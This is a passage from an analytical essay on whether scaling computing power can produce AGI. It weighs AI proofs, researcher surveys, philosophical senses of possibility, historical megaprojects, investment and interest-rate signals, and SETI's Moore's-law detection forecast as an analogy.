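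These results rule out the simplest version of the complaint that LLMs only repeat their training data, because the proofs weren't in the data. Blind search isn't a good explanation either, since a 100-step proof with 50 choices at each step has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. The system must be good at picking promising steps, which is a large part of what people mean by having ideas in mathematics. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also contradicted an assumption that computer scientists had used to derive many other results.

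However, people had chosen the questions. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Nakanune.ru that AI systems solve problems people have already posed and have not yet shown they can formulate scientific problems themselves. According to Faisal, ARC Prize similarly thinks the year's proofs show that the leading systems can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. People also took part in some of the proofs. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

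Posing a good question is a different skill from answering one. It requires judging what is worth knowing before anyone can check the answer, and sometimes inventing a new concept. Valiant, for example, had to define what it means for a formula to be hard to compute before anyone could ask which formulas are. If an AI system introduced a concept or question that specialists then chose to work on, that would be strong evidence of this skill. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for what it calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

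The proofs support the broad scaling claim because they show that AI systems can find arguments that eluded experts for decades. They don't show that such systems can find a new design for AI, which is much harder to check than a proof. They also don't show how much of the ability came from compute and how much from better training.

### Who rejects which claim

Most of the best-known skeptics reject only the strict claim that more computing power alone will produce artificial general intelligence, though press reports often treat them as a single camp. LeCun said in 2025 that making LLMs larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He was talking only about LLMs, and he expects a different design to succeed. That design will also have to train on a great deal of data.

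Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes close to stating the broad claim. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field is now in an "age of research again, just with big computers". On this view, progress will need new ideas, and researchers will use large amounts of compute to develop them. Sutton also rejects the strict claim for LLMs, but he holds that the methods that make the best use of computation will win in the end.

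Chollet's foundation took a similar view of the strict claim. ARC Prize (2025) wrote in its review of that year's contest that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". The foundation looks for those ideas through contests in which systems run on limited hardware, so it evidently doesn't think that only the owners of the largest data centers can find them. That is compatible with the broad claim, which isn't about who will have the ideas.

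Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview that the odds were about even that scaling existing methods would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence.

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there was probably "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat from Altman's statement 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

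The passage that Marcus quotes doesn't support the headline. Altman predicted that a better architecture exists, but that doesn't mean AGI is impossible without one. Extra compute could have made up for much of the transformer's advantage, so a similar improvement might bring AGI closer without being necessary for it. Altman's suggestion that AI should help find the better architecture is a practical version of the broad claim.

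Marcus goes further than the others. He thinks that AGI needs new architectures and also calls the money going into data centers a bad bargain. This implies that he doubts the broad claim, or at least doubts that using this much compute is a sensible way to look for the missing ideas. Van Rooij and colleagues reject both claims, since their intractability argument is meant to cover every possible method of learning from data. Their position conflicts with Sutskever's almost as much as with the view that larger LLMs will be enough.

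### What researchers said in 2025

Skeptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 as part of a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of AI researchers, and few, if any, worked at the companies with the most experience of scaling.

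The 76 percent may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Only slightly more than 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning. If the same share answered the question on AGI, the 76 percent represents about 200 people.

Newspapers and websites sometimes changed the survey's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 percent of the 475 respondents had doubts about scaling up large language models. The survey asked more broadly about "current AI approaches", which include methods other than LLMs. The word "current" was also vague, because the association ran the survey between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, as the first reasoning models were appearing. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a current approach,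 while others may have considered it new.

That ambiguity makes it hard to say how well the majority's opinion has held up. Much of the progress since then came from scaling up reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. People who counted these as current approaches in 2025 should now be less confident that scaling will fail, but those who meant only larger pretraining runs can say that the progress came from a change of method, as they predicted.

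In the same survey, 61.8 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would need to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The 2026 results fit this view poorly if it means that programmers must build in the rules, because GPT-6 Astra invented its own symbolic notation while playing. But checking the mathematical proofs relied partly on symbolic software, so the respondents weren't entirely wrong about its usefulness.

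None of this refutes the majority, because AGI has not arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. The model could still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem, and Mollick found the remaining weaknesses harder to describe.

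## What imagining or funding a goal can show

Some arguments for expecting AGI don't depend on what today's machines can do. People can picture a generally intelligent machine in detail, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the hope of building one. How strong either fact is as evidence depends partly on what "possible" means.

### Four senses of "possible"

A goal is possible in the weakest sense if its description contains no contradiction. It is possible in stronger senses if the laws of physics allow it, if people could reach it with known methods, and if they could afford to.

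Turning lead into gold shows how much these senses can differ. The idea involves no contradiction, and physics allows it, because a lead atom that loses three protons becomes gold. Alchemists had no method that could work, since heat and chemicals don't change an atom's nucleus. Physicists now have a method, and between 2015 and 2018 collisions in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva turned lead into about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold, worth far less than the electricity used.

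Being able to imagine a goal is evidence, at most, that it is possible in the weakest sense. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that nothing people can clearly imagine is absolutely impossible, but people can miss a contradiction in what they imagine. For more than two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. They could describe the task precisely, yet in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved, through his work on the number π, that it is impossible.

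The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent example. Before October 2026, a computer scientist could imagine a proof of it as easily as a refutation. But the hypothesis is false, and mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so a correct proof was never possible.

Philosophers disagree about how much even careful imagining can show. David Chalmers defends a link between what is conceivable and what is possible, but the link is strongest for an ideal reasoner who would find every hidden contradiction. Peter van Inwagen is more skeptical. To learn by imagining that iron could be transparent, he argues, a person would have to imagine the metal's structure in enough detail to see how light gets through, and picturing a clear metal bar doesn't do that. By that standard, a film about an intelligent robot is no evidence that anyone could build one, because it shows what the robot does but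 not how it works.

Defining AGI doesn't show that it can be built either. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans compares defining AGI into existence to the medieval theologian Anselm's attempt to deduce God's existence from a definition of God.

The human brain is good evidence that AGI is possible in the two weaker senses, since it shows that physics allows general intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for a much stronger conclusion, that people can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if a change were impossible to bring about whatever anyone knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature. A law of physics would explain the regularity, so physics would forbid the change.

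Even if Deutsch is right, his principle gives no date or method, and it allows for knowledge that people never find. It also gives little support to the strict scaling claim, as his own views show. In a 2012 essay, he argued that physics guarantees AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he also wrote that the field had made no progress toward AGI in six decades, which he blamed on a missing philosophical idea about how minds create explanations.

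### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

A funded project usually has some early results, and its supporters treat these as first steps toward the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were mistaken to do this, and he called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of it as the belief that researchers "have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. The monkey does get closer to the Moon, but no tree is tall enough for even a better climber to reach it.

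Dreyfus's own predictions did badly. In the 1960s he believed that digital computers would remain incapable of activities that depend on context, such as ordinary conversation and riddles, and that AI was already near its limits. In a scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the computer scientist Seymour Papert singled out Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, and LLMs, which run on digital computers, now hold ordinary conversations.

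Dreyfus was closer to the truth about methods. He doubted that explicit rules could capture everyday understanding, and he liked a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that machines might have to work with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks come much closer to working this way than the programs of the 1960s did. Dreyfus was wrong to think that this required something other than a digital computer.

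The fallacy is real even though Dreyfus misjudged where AI would stop. An early success supports a method only to the extent that the success is less likely if the method will eventually fail than if it will work. Suppose a skeptic gives a method a 20 percent chance of reaching its goal, and a method that works would produce a certain early success 90 percent of the time. If a method that eventually fails would produce the same success 60 percent of the time, the success should raise the skeptic's estimate only to 27 percent. If a failing method would produce it just 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 69 percent. Monkeys can climb trees whether or not trees lead to the Moon, so a climb is no evidence that they do.

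Mitchell notes that people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward more general AI. Deep Blue's method could excel at chess without being useful for anything else. GPT-3 was a better candidate for such a step because it could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which would not be expected of a purely narrow system. Later GPT models have done a much wider range of work.

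The same reasoning applies to the results of 2026. If a skeptic predicts that LLMs will fail at some kind of problem and they then succeed, that counts against the skeptic's view. It counts for less if the developer could have trained the model on similar problems, as with the ARC-AGI-3 games, because a method with a low ceiling might also succeed that way.

### Rockets, steam engines and missing theories

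Evans's comparison with the Apollo program points to a different weakness, which is that the distance to the goal is unknown. Evans writes that Isaac Newton could in principle have used the Saturn rocket's specifications to work out whether it would reach the Moon.

The calculation uses the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass before the engine fires, and m₁ is its mass afterward. To leave Earth orbit for the Moon, Apollo had to gain about 3.1 kilometers per second, and its engine's exhaust moved at about 4.1. The ratio m₀/m₁ therefore had to be e^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, so slightly more than half the mass in orbit had to be fuel. An engineer could work this out before anyone built the rocket.

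Scaling laws let AI developers make a similar calculation for prediction error, but not for how low the error must go to reach AGI.

Apollo's engineers did not have a complete theory either. In early tests of the F-1 engine, pressure waves in the combustion chamber sometimes destroyed the engine, and nobody could calculate a design that would prevent them. The engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. They set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the burning would become steady again, and kept changing the plate that injected the fuel until it did. Evans exaggerates when he says that people knew why the rockets didn't explode, but the engineers did have a quick and unmistakable test of whether a change worked.

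Engineers have often gone further than this without a theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained what limits such engines. Meanwhile, engineers measured how much water an engine could pump per bushel of coal and kept improving the figure, which eventually rose more than tenfold.

Carnot's theory of 1824 showed that heat engines have a maximum efficiency, which the measurements could not show. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h and T_c are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 26 percent. Before Carnot, engine builders could see that engines were improving but could not know how much improvement was left, and AI developers are in much the same position today.

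The steam engine is good evidence that people can improve a machine for a long time without understanding it. It is weaker evidence that they will reach a particular distant goal, because its builders didn't have one and each improvement was useful simply because it pumped more water. Evans considers the reply that AI is in an empirical stage, as physics was when Galileo made observations that Newton later explained. He answers that people can see the rocket going up but don't know how far away the Moon is. METR's time horizons have weakened that answer only for software tasks.

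### Five questions to ask of a funded goal

A skeptical post on the blog New Savanna complained that people have no framework for judging plans to build AGI, and asked how to tell such goals from those that engineers can properly assess. The arguments so far suggest five questions:

1. Is the goal known to be possible? An existing example is the best evidence, and a picture or a budget is none.
2. Is the distance known? If so, planners can work out roughly how much money and time they need.
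3. Does more input measurably bring the goal closer? Without such a measurement, a project may be climbing a tree.
4. Can the input keep growing for long enough? A method that works may still cost too much.
5. Would anyone notice failure? If a project would receive money whatever its results, its funding says little about its prospects.

Five well-known projects show how the questions work:

| Project | Budget | Target | Outcome |
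|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | About $2 billion | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | First test in July 1945 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | $3 billion over 15 years | The sequence of human DNA by 2005 | Sequence declared complete in 2003 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–1992 | More than ¥50 billion, about $400 million | Computers that could reason, converse and interpret images | Fast machines for logic, with few users |
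| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | Planned €1.2 billion, spent about €600 million | A simulation of the human brain | Brain atlases and research tools |
| ITER fusion reactor, since 2006 | Planned about €5 billion, now over €20 billion | First operation in 2016 | Research operation planned for 2034 |

Scientists on the Manhattan Project could measure how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Enrico Fermi's group measured this average in piles of uranium and graphite. It was about 0.87 in 1941, and purer materials and better arrangements raised it above 1 in 1942. Failure was also easy to notice. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the bomb design planned for it, and the laboratory at Los Alamos abandoned that design within months.

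The planners of the Human Genome Project could measure how much work remained because human DNA has about 3 billion letters. At the start, reading one letter cost something like $10, so at that price the job would have cost ten times the budget. The planners expected the price to fall, and it did. The 2003 sequence was missing about 8 percent of the genome, which researchers filled in by 2022. Many of the medical benefits that supporters had hoped for took much longer than the sequence, so a project can meet its target without delivering what people imagined when they funded it.

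The Fifth Generation project shows that computing power can be a misleading measure of progress. It aimed to build machines that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical steps a second, and its final machines roughly reached the lower figure, but they did not gain the abilities that this speed was supposed to bring. According to Mitchell, the project's programs were brittle and lacked generality, and the Strategic Computing Initiative, the American response, had similar trouble. The Fifth Generation's managers could measure computing speed, but they had no evidence that increasing it brought general intelligence closer. Today's developers have better evidence, because loss and many test results improve as compute grows.

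The Human Brain Project set out to simulate something that already existed in nature, but nobody knew how much detail a useful simulation needed, and there was no agreed way to measure whether a simulation was becoming more like a brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting the project's direction and management, and its leaders later put more emphasis on research tools. Outsiders noticed the problem early, but funding continued for a different purpose.

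Fusion does better on most of the questions. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, and physicists know that a reactor needs the product of its fuel's density, temperature and heat-retention time to exceed a certain value. This product rose about ten-thousandfold in the 30 years to 2000. Progress then slowed, largely because the next step required a machine as big and expensive as ITER. In 2022 an American laser facility got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A goal can therefore be possible, and see rapid, measurable progress, yet still be reached decades late because the input stops growing.

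These cases are illustrations and can't show that the questions predict success. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, but there are only five projects here, all chosen with their outcomes known. Someone with a different opinion could choose five others.

Hindsight also affects the answers. It now seems obvious that an atomic bomb was possible, but in 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr thought that making one would require turning a whole country into a factory. A fair test would take a long list of projects not selected by outcome and use only what people knew when each one began. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, comes closer to this by drawing on a database of more than 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Most were ordinary projects such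 as roads, buildings and computer systems, so the record for goals that nobody has reached before is unlikely to be better.

AGI does not closely match any of the five projects. Like fusion, it has an example in nature and shows measurable progress, and the growth in its inputs may soon become too expensive to sustain. As with the Human Brain Project, nobody knows how far away the goal is. Failure might also be hard to notice, because the companies have no agreed definition of AGI and can move their target dates.

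### Spending as a forecast

Funding could still be indirect evidence that a goal is achievable. Executives who spend very large sums have presumably studied the prospects, and some have seen models that the public has not. Sarma and colleagues call this the "market weight signal" and describe investment by the large technology companies as an implicit forecast.

They also argue that the scale of spending sets today's boom apart from earlier ones. By their figures, Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge and the most ambitious single AI project of the 1980s boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. By 2025, the big technology companies were spending more than 600 times that amount every year. Other estimates of Cyc's cost are much lower, which would make the gap even larger.

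The size of an investment by itself, though, is a poor guide to whether the goal can be reached. Earlier investors in AI also believed in what they were funding. In Mitchell's history of the field, apparent breakthroughs repeatedly led to confident predictions and generous funding, and the money disappeared when progress stalled.

Sarma and colleagues themselves list several reasons for caution. The companies that make the boldest predictions are often the ones that invest the most, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent. An executive who has promised that AGI will arrive soon has to spend accordingly, and outsiders may then treat the spending as confirmation of the promise. A few very rich companies may also spend heavily on AI because they have few other attractive uses for their money.

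A company may also invest heavily because it fears that a rival will build AGI first. Suppose it would lose $2 trillion in value if that happened, and could prevent the loss by spending $100 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is more than 5 percent. So even a rational investment of that size may show only that the company puts the chance above 5 percent. In an interview quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that there will be too much building and that "everybody's going to race".

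Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to calculate how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending. They start from the principle that a company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth only just earns back its cost. In their model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so a company that expects its productivity to double should want twice as much equipment. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment they project for 2027.

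That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to the American economy's total growth by 2030. This is a lot for one technology, but far less than most people expect from AGI. The model also produces scenarios with up to 58 percentage points of extra growth. To get them, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another productivity jump of the same size in each of two years. They chose this assumption to match the range of industry forecasts, so these scenarios partly restate the industry's own predictions.

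The calculation also assumes that the companies are right about their future profits. Wachter and Wachter compare AI investment, which they put at 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2026, with telecommunications investment in the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5 percent. The telecommunications companies' spending was good evidence of what they believed, but a poor guide to their future earnings. They were right that internet traffic would grow, but they built far more capacity than customers would pay for at the time, and several of the largest went bankrupt.

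Revenue is better evidence than investment, because customers pay for what a product can already do. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, the economist Basil Halperin says in an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The Fifth Generation project never had customers like Anthropic's. Strong sales show that today's models are useful, but a company can earn a good return on data centers without ever reaching AGI. Halperin considers it quite plausible that AI companies will grow very fast while the economy only has a boom like the one in the late 1990s.

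Investors can also see disappointing results in sales, at least about the products. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 partly because of concern about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*.

### What interest rates can add

If spending counts as a forecast, so do the prices of other investments. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the best place to look for such a forecast is the long-term real interest rate (the rate after inflation). They consider AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction, which is a more extreme event than AGI as defined here.

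The prospect of either fast growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more interest. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

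In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + m

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Chow and colleagues also found the predicted link in past data, including inflation-linked bonds from four countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates.

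In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either such AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. Halperin reports that by March 2026 the American 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He thinks this means investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon.

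The word "confident" matters because a small chance of explosive growth would hardly affect the rate. Take a bond that pays $1 after inflation in 30 years. In the extreme case, explosive growth makes that dollar worthless to investors because they will be immensely rich or dead by then. If investors give this scenario a probability p and their other expectations don't change, the bond's price falls by at most the fraction p, and its yearly interest rate rises by at most −ln(1 − p)/30. That maximum is 0.35 percentage points for a probability of 10 percent, 2.3 points for 50 percent, and 5.4 points for 80 percent. A real rate of 2.75 percent is therefore hard to reconcile with near-certainty about explosive growth in the next decade or so, but it is compatible with a 10 or 20 percent chance.

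Interest rates kept rising during 2026. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that real borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade in August. By early October, the 10-year US Treasury yield, not adjusted for inflation, was 5.34 percent, the highest since 2002. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. They considered inflation and government deficits more important.

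These causes are difficult to separate. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, which pushes up interest rates whether or not the data centers ever produce AGI. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may be adjusting to the companies' larger spending plans and their economic effects. If so, part of the apparent signal from interest rates comes from the investment boom, and treating the two as separate evidence would count the boom twice.

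The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond markets around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. The simple model predicts that rates would rise, unless the releases made investors less optimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes.

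Economists have proposed other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares while lowering the expected income of those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds. It might also send more money to wealthy households, which save a large part of it, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell these explanations apart with their data. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously but don't show what they expect it to do.

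In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth of about 7 percent raises the interest rate on safe investments by only about half a percentage point, because people facing an uncertain future want safe savings. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, that rate falls to nearly zero even as AGI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If either model is roughly right, moderate interest rates are weak evidence against AGI.

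The argument from interest rates is strongest against people who treat data center spending as the market's judgment on AGI. Halperin points out that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is close, while bond investors, who also lose money when they are wrong, show no such confidence. Anyone who counts the spending as evidence for AGI must also count interest rates as evidence against it. Both groups are judging from the same products and test results as everyone else, except that the companies also know about their unreleased models.

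## SETI: growing search power, unknown target

In 2004 the astronomer Seth Shostak used the growth of computing power to forecast that people would detect a signal from another civilization by about 2025. That year passed without a detection. Among the projects that critics compare with AGI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the closest parallel to the compute argument, because Shostak also multiplied a fast-growing input by an unknown number.

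### How a radio search works

The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed in 1959 that astronomers listen for radio signals from other stars. The Planetary Society's *Is There Anybody out There?* (2017) explains that they favored frequencies between 1 and 10,000 megahertz, partly because higher frequencies take more power to transmit. Frank Drake made the first search in 1960, listening to two nearby stars.

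Most searches look for narrowband signals, which put all their power into a tiny range of frequencies. Margot (2026) notes in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that natural sources can't produce a signal narrower than about a millionth of its frequency. At 1.4 gigahertz that limit is 1,400 hertz, so a much narrower signal would have to come from a machine. Margot's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses channels 3 hertz wide.

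Nobody knows which frequency a distant transmitter would use, and there are 9 billion one-hertz channels between 1 and 10 gigahertz. A computer splits the incoming radio noise into channels with a Fourier transform, which calculates the power at each frequency. The software must also test many rates of drift, because the motion of the planets slowly changes a signal's frequency. A signal with no drift probably comes from a transmitter on Earth, and one that appears wherever the telescope points is also local interference.

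The speed of a search therefore depends heavily on computers. Shostak wrote in Nautilus that the Allen Telescope Array in California could examine three stars at once, and more computing power could raise this to over 100. The search equipment at MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, takes in about 1.75 trillion bits a second.

### A date from Moore's law

Shostak, who works at the SETI Institute in California, announced the forecast in a speech in Bremen. In the published version, Shostak (2003), in *Alien life is not so far away*, put the first detection between 2014 and 2027. A paper in the journal *Acta Astronautica* followed in 2004. Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* gives its main inputs:

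- The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars and between 10,000 and 1 million radio transmitters.
- Computer processing power doubles every 18 months until 2015 and every 36 months after that.
- Astronomers get the telescopes they were planning, including the Allen array.

The number of transmitters came from a formula that Drake wrote in 1961:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilizations people might hear from. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. The next three terms are the fractions of these planets that develop life, then intelligence, then radio. L is how many years a civilization keeps transmitting. Astronomers have learned a lot about planets since Drake wrote the equation, but they have no measurements for the last four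 terms.

Drake put N at 10,000, assuming that a civilization lasts about 10,000 years, and said in Scientific American's *Contact* that "guess" was the right word for this. Carl Sagan estimated a million or more. According to Kanellos's *Intelligent life up there?* (2004), Shostak used Drake's lower figure to get the 2025 date.

A simple calculation provides a rough check on the forecast. A million transmitters among 100 billion stars is one for every 100,000 stars, which is about the number of stars within 200 light-years of Earth. With 10,000 transmitters, there is one for every 10 million stars, about the number within roughly 900 light-years. These distances are consistent with Shostak's estimate that the nearest signal is between 200 and 1,000 light-years away. Astronomers had looked carefully at fewer than 1,000 stars at the time. Going from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, which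 would happen by about 2023 under Shostak's assumptions.

In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, Shostak (2009) bet the audience a cup of coffee that a detection would come within two dozen years. He had already made the same bet in Bremen, with a deadline of 2027. In The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee*, he later bet on 2036, now assuming that search speed doubles about every two years. He expected astronomers to have examined a million star systems by then, and said his "gut" told him that was the right number. This deadline was nine years later than the Bremen one, but the million-star target was the same as in 2009.

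H. Paul Shuch, who ran the separate SETI League, accepted that astronomers could forecast the speed of their searches. But he objected in *When Will We Achieve Contact?* that they had no control over the transmitting end. He suspected that the predicted date had more to do with raising money for the Allen array, since investors want to know when to expect a return. He also pointed out that Shostak's paper assumed all N transmitters were detectable, and ignored how powerful they were and how often they were on. Shostak replied that he had used the SETI community's own assumptions, which is a fair description of his method but doesn't make the assumptions any better supported.

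### The chance of a detection

Suppose that a fraction f of stars have a transmitter that the search would detect. The chance that n randomly chosen stars include at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

because (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n are silent. When f is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−fn), so the result depends on the product of f and n.

| Detectable transmitters in the Galaxy | f | After 1,000 stars | After 1 million | After 10 million |
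|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*A SETI Reality Check* (Cordova, 2020) estimates that if the Galaxy has had a million technological societies over its history and each lasted a million years, only about 100 would exist at any one time.

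With Drake's 10,000 transmitters, a search of a million stars has only a 10 percent chance of success. The chance improves if astronomers can pick out promising stars. If all the transmitters are around one-tenth of the stars, and astronomers search a million of only those, then f, the fraction of stars with transmitters, rises to one in a million and the chance of success to 63 percent.

A search must cover about 0.69/f stars to have an even chance of success. If f is ten times smaller than expected, the search needs ten times as many stars, or 3.3 more doublings. That takes five more years if the number of stars doubles every 18 months, and ten if it doubles every 36. Even if f is a thousand times smaller than expected, the search takes only 15 to 30 years longer, which helps explain how Shostak could call the prediction "rather definite". But if f is zero, the search will never find a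 signal, however many stars it covers.

A search that finds nothing should lower the searcher's estimate of f. Suppose someone thinks f is equally likely to be one in a million or zero. They would have a 37 percent chance of hearing nothing from a million stars if f were one in a million, and would be certain to hear nothing if it were zero. After a million silent stars, the probability they assign to one in a million should fall from 50 percent to 27 percent, and after five million, to less than 1 percent. Someone who thought f was one in a billion would learn almost nothing from a million silent stars, because they already expected silence.

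Astronomers usually report an upper limit on f. Margot uses the formula

f_max = (1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)) / (η × D)

where CL is the confidence level, η is the share of detectable signals that the software actually catches, and D is the share of the time that the transmitter points at Earth. At 95 percent confidence, with η and D close to 1, this is about 3/n.

### What the searches have found

Margot's group has recorded about 106 million narrowband signals from the direction of 70,857 stars, and all of them were human-made. The group concludes that fewer than 6.3 stars in 100,000 within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter it could detect. If the same limit held across the Galaxy, more than six million such stars could still exist. The limit also applies only to transmitters that always point at Earth, with a beam over 2,000 times as strong as that of the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto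 Rico.

*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) sets a tighter limit by counting every star in the telescope's view, including those behind the intended target. Counted this way, one survey's 1,229 pointings cover about 6.2 million objects, and at most about one system in 100,000 within 8,000 light-years has a transmitter of similar strength. That corresponds to a million such systems in the Galaxy, the top of Shostak's range. The limit holds only for signals with almost no drift in frequency. When Margot simulated a widely used type of search software, the software detected 25 percent of signals drifting by 2 hertz a second and 6 percent of those drifting by about 9.

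A civilization might also spread its transmissions over a wide band, as people increasingly do. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for such emissions and found 51 radio sources that each seemed to match a star. Fifty matched stars known to emit radio waves naturally, and the other turned out not to be at its star's position. For a typical star, the survey could have detected only a transmitter about a million times as strong as all of Earth's present radio leakage.

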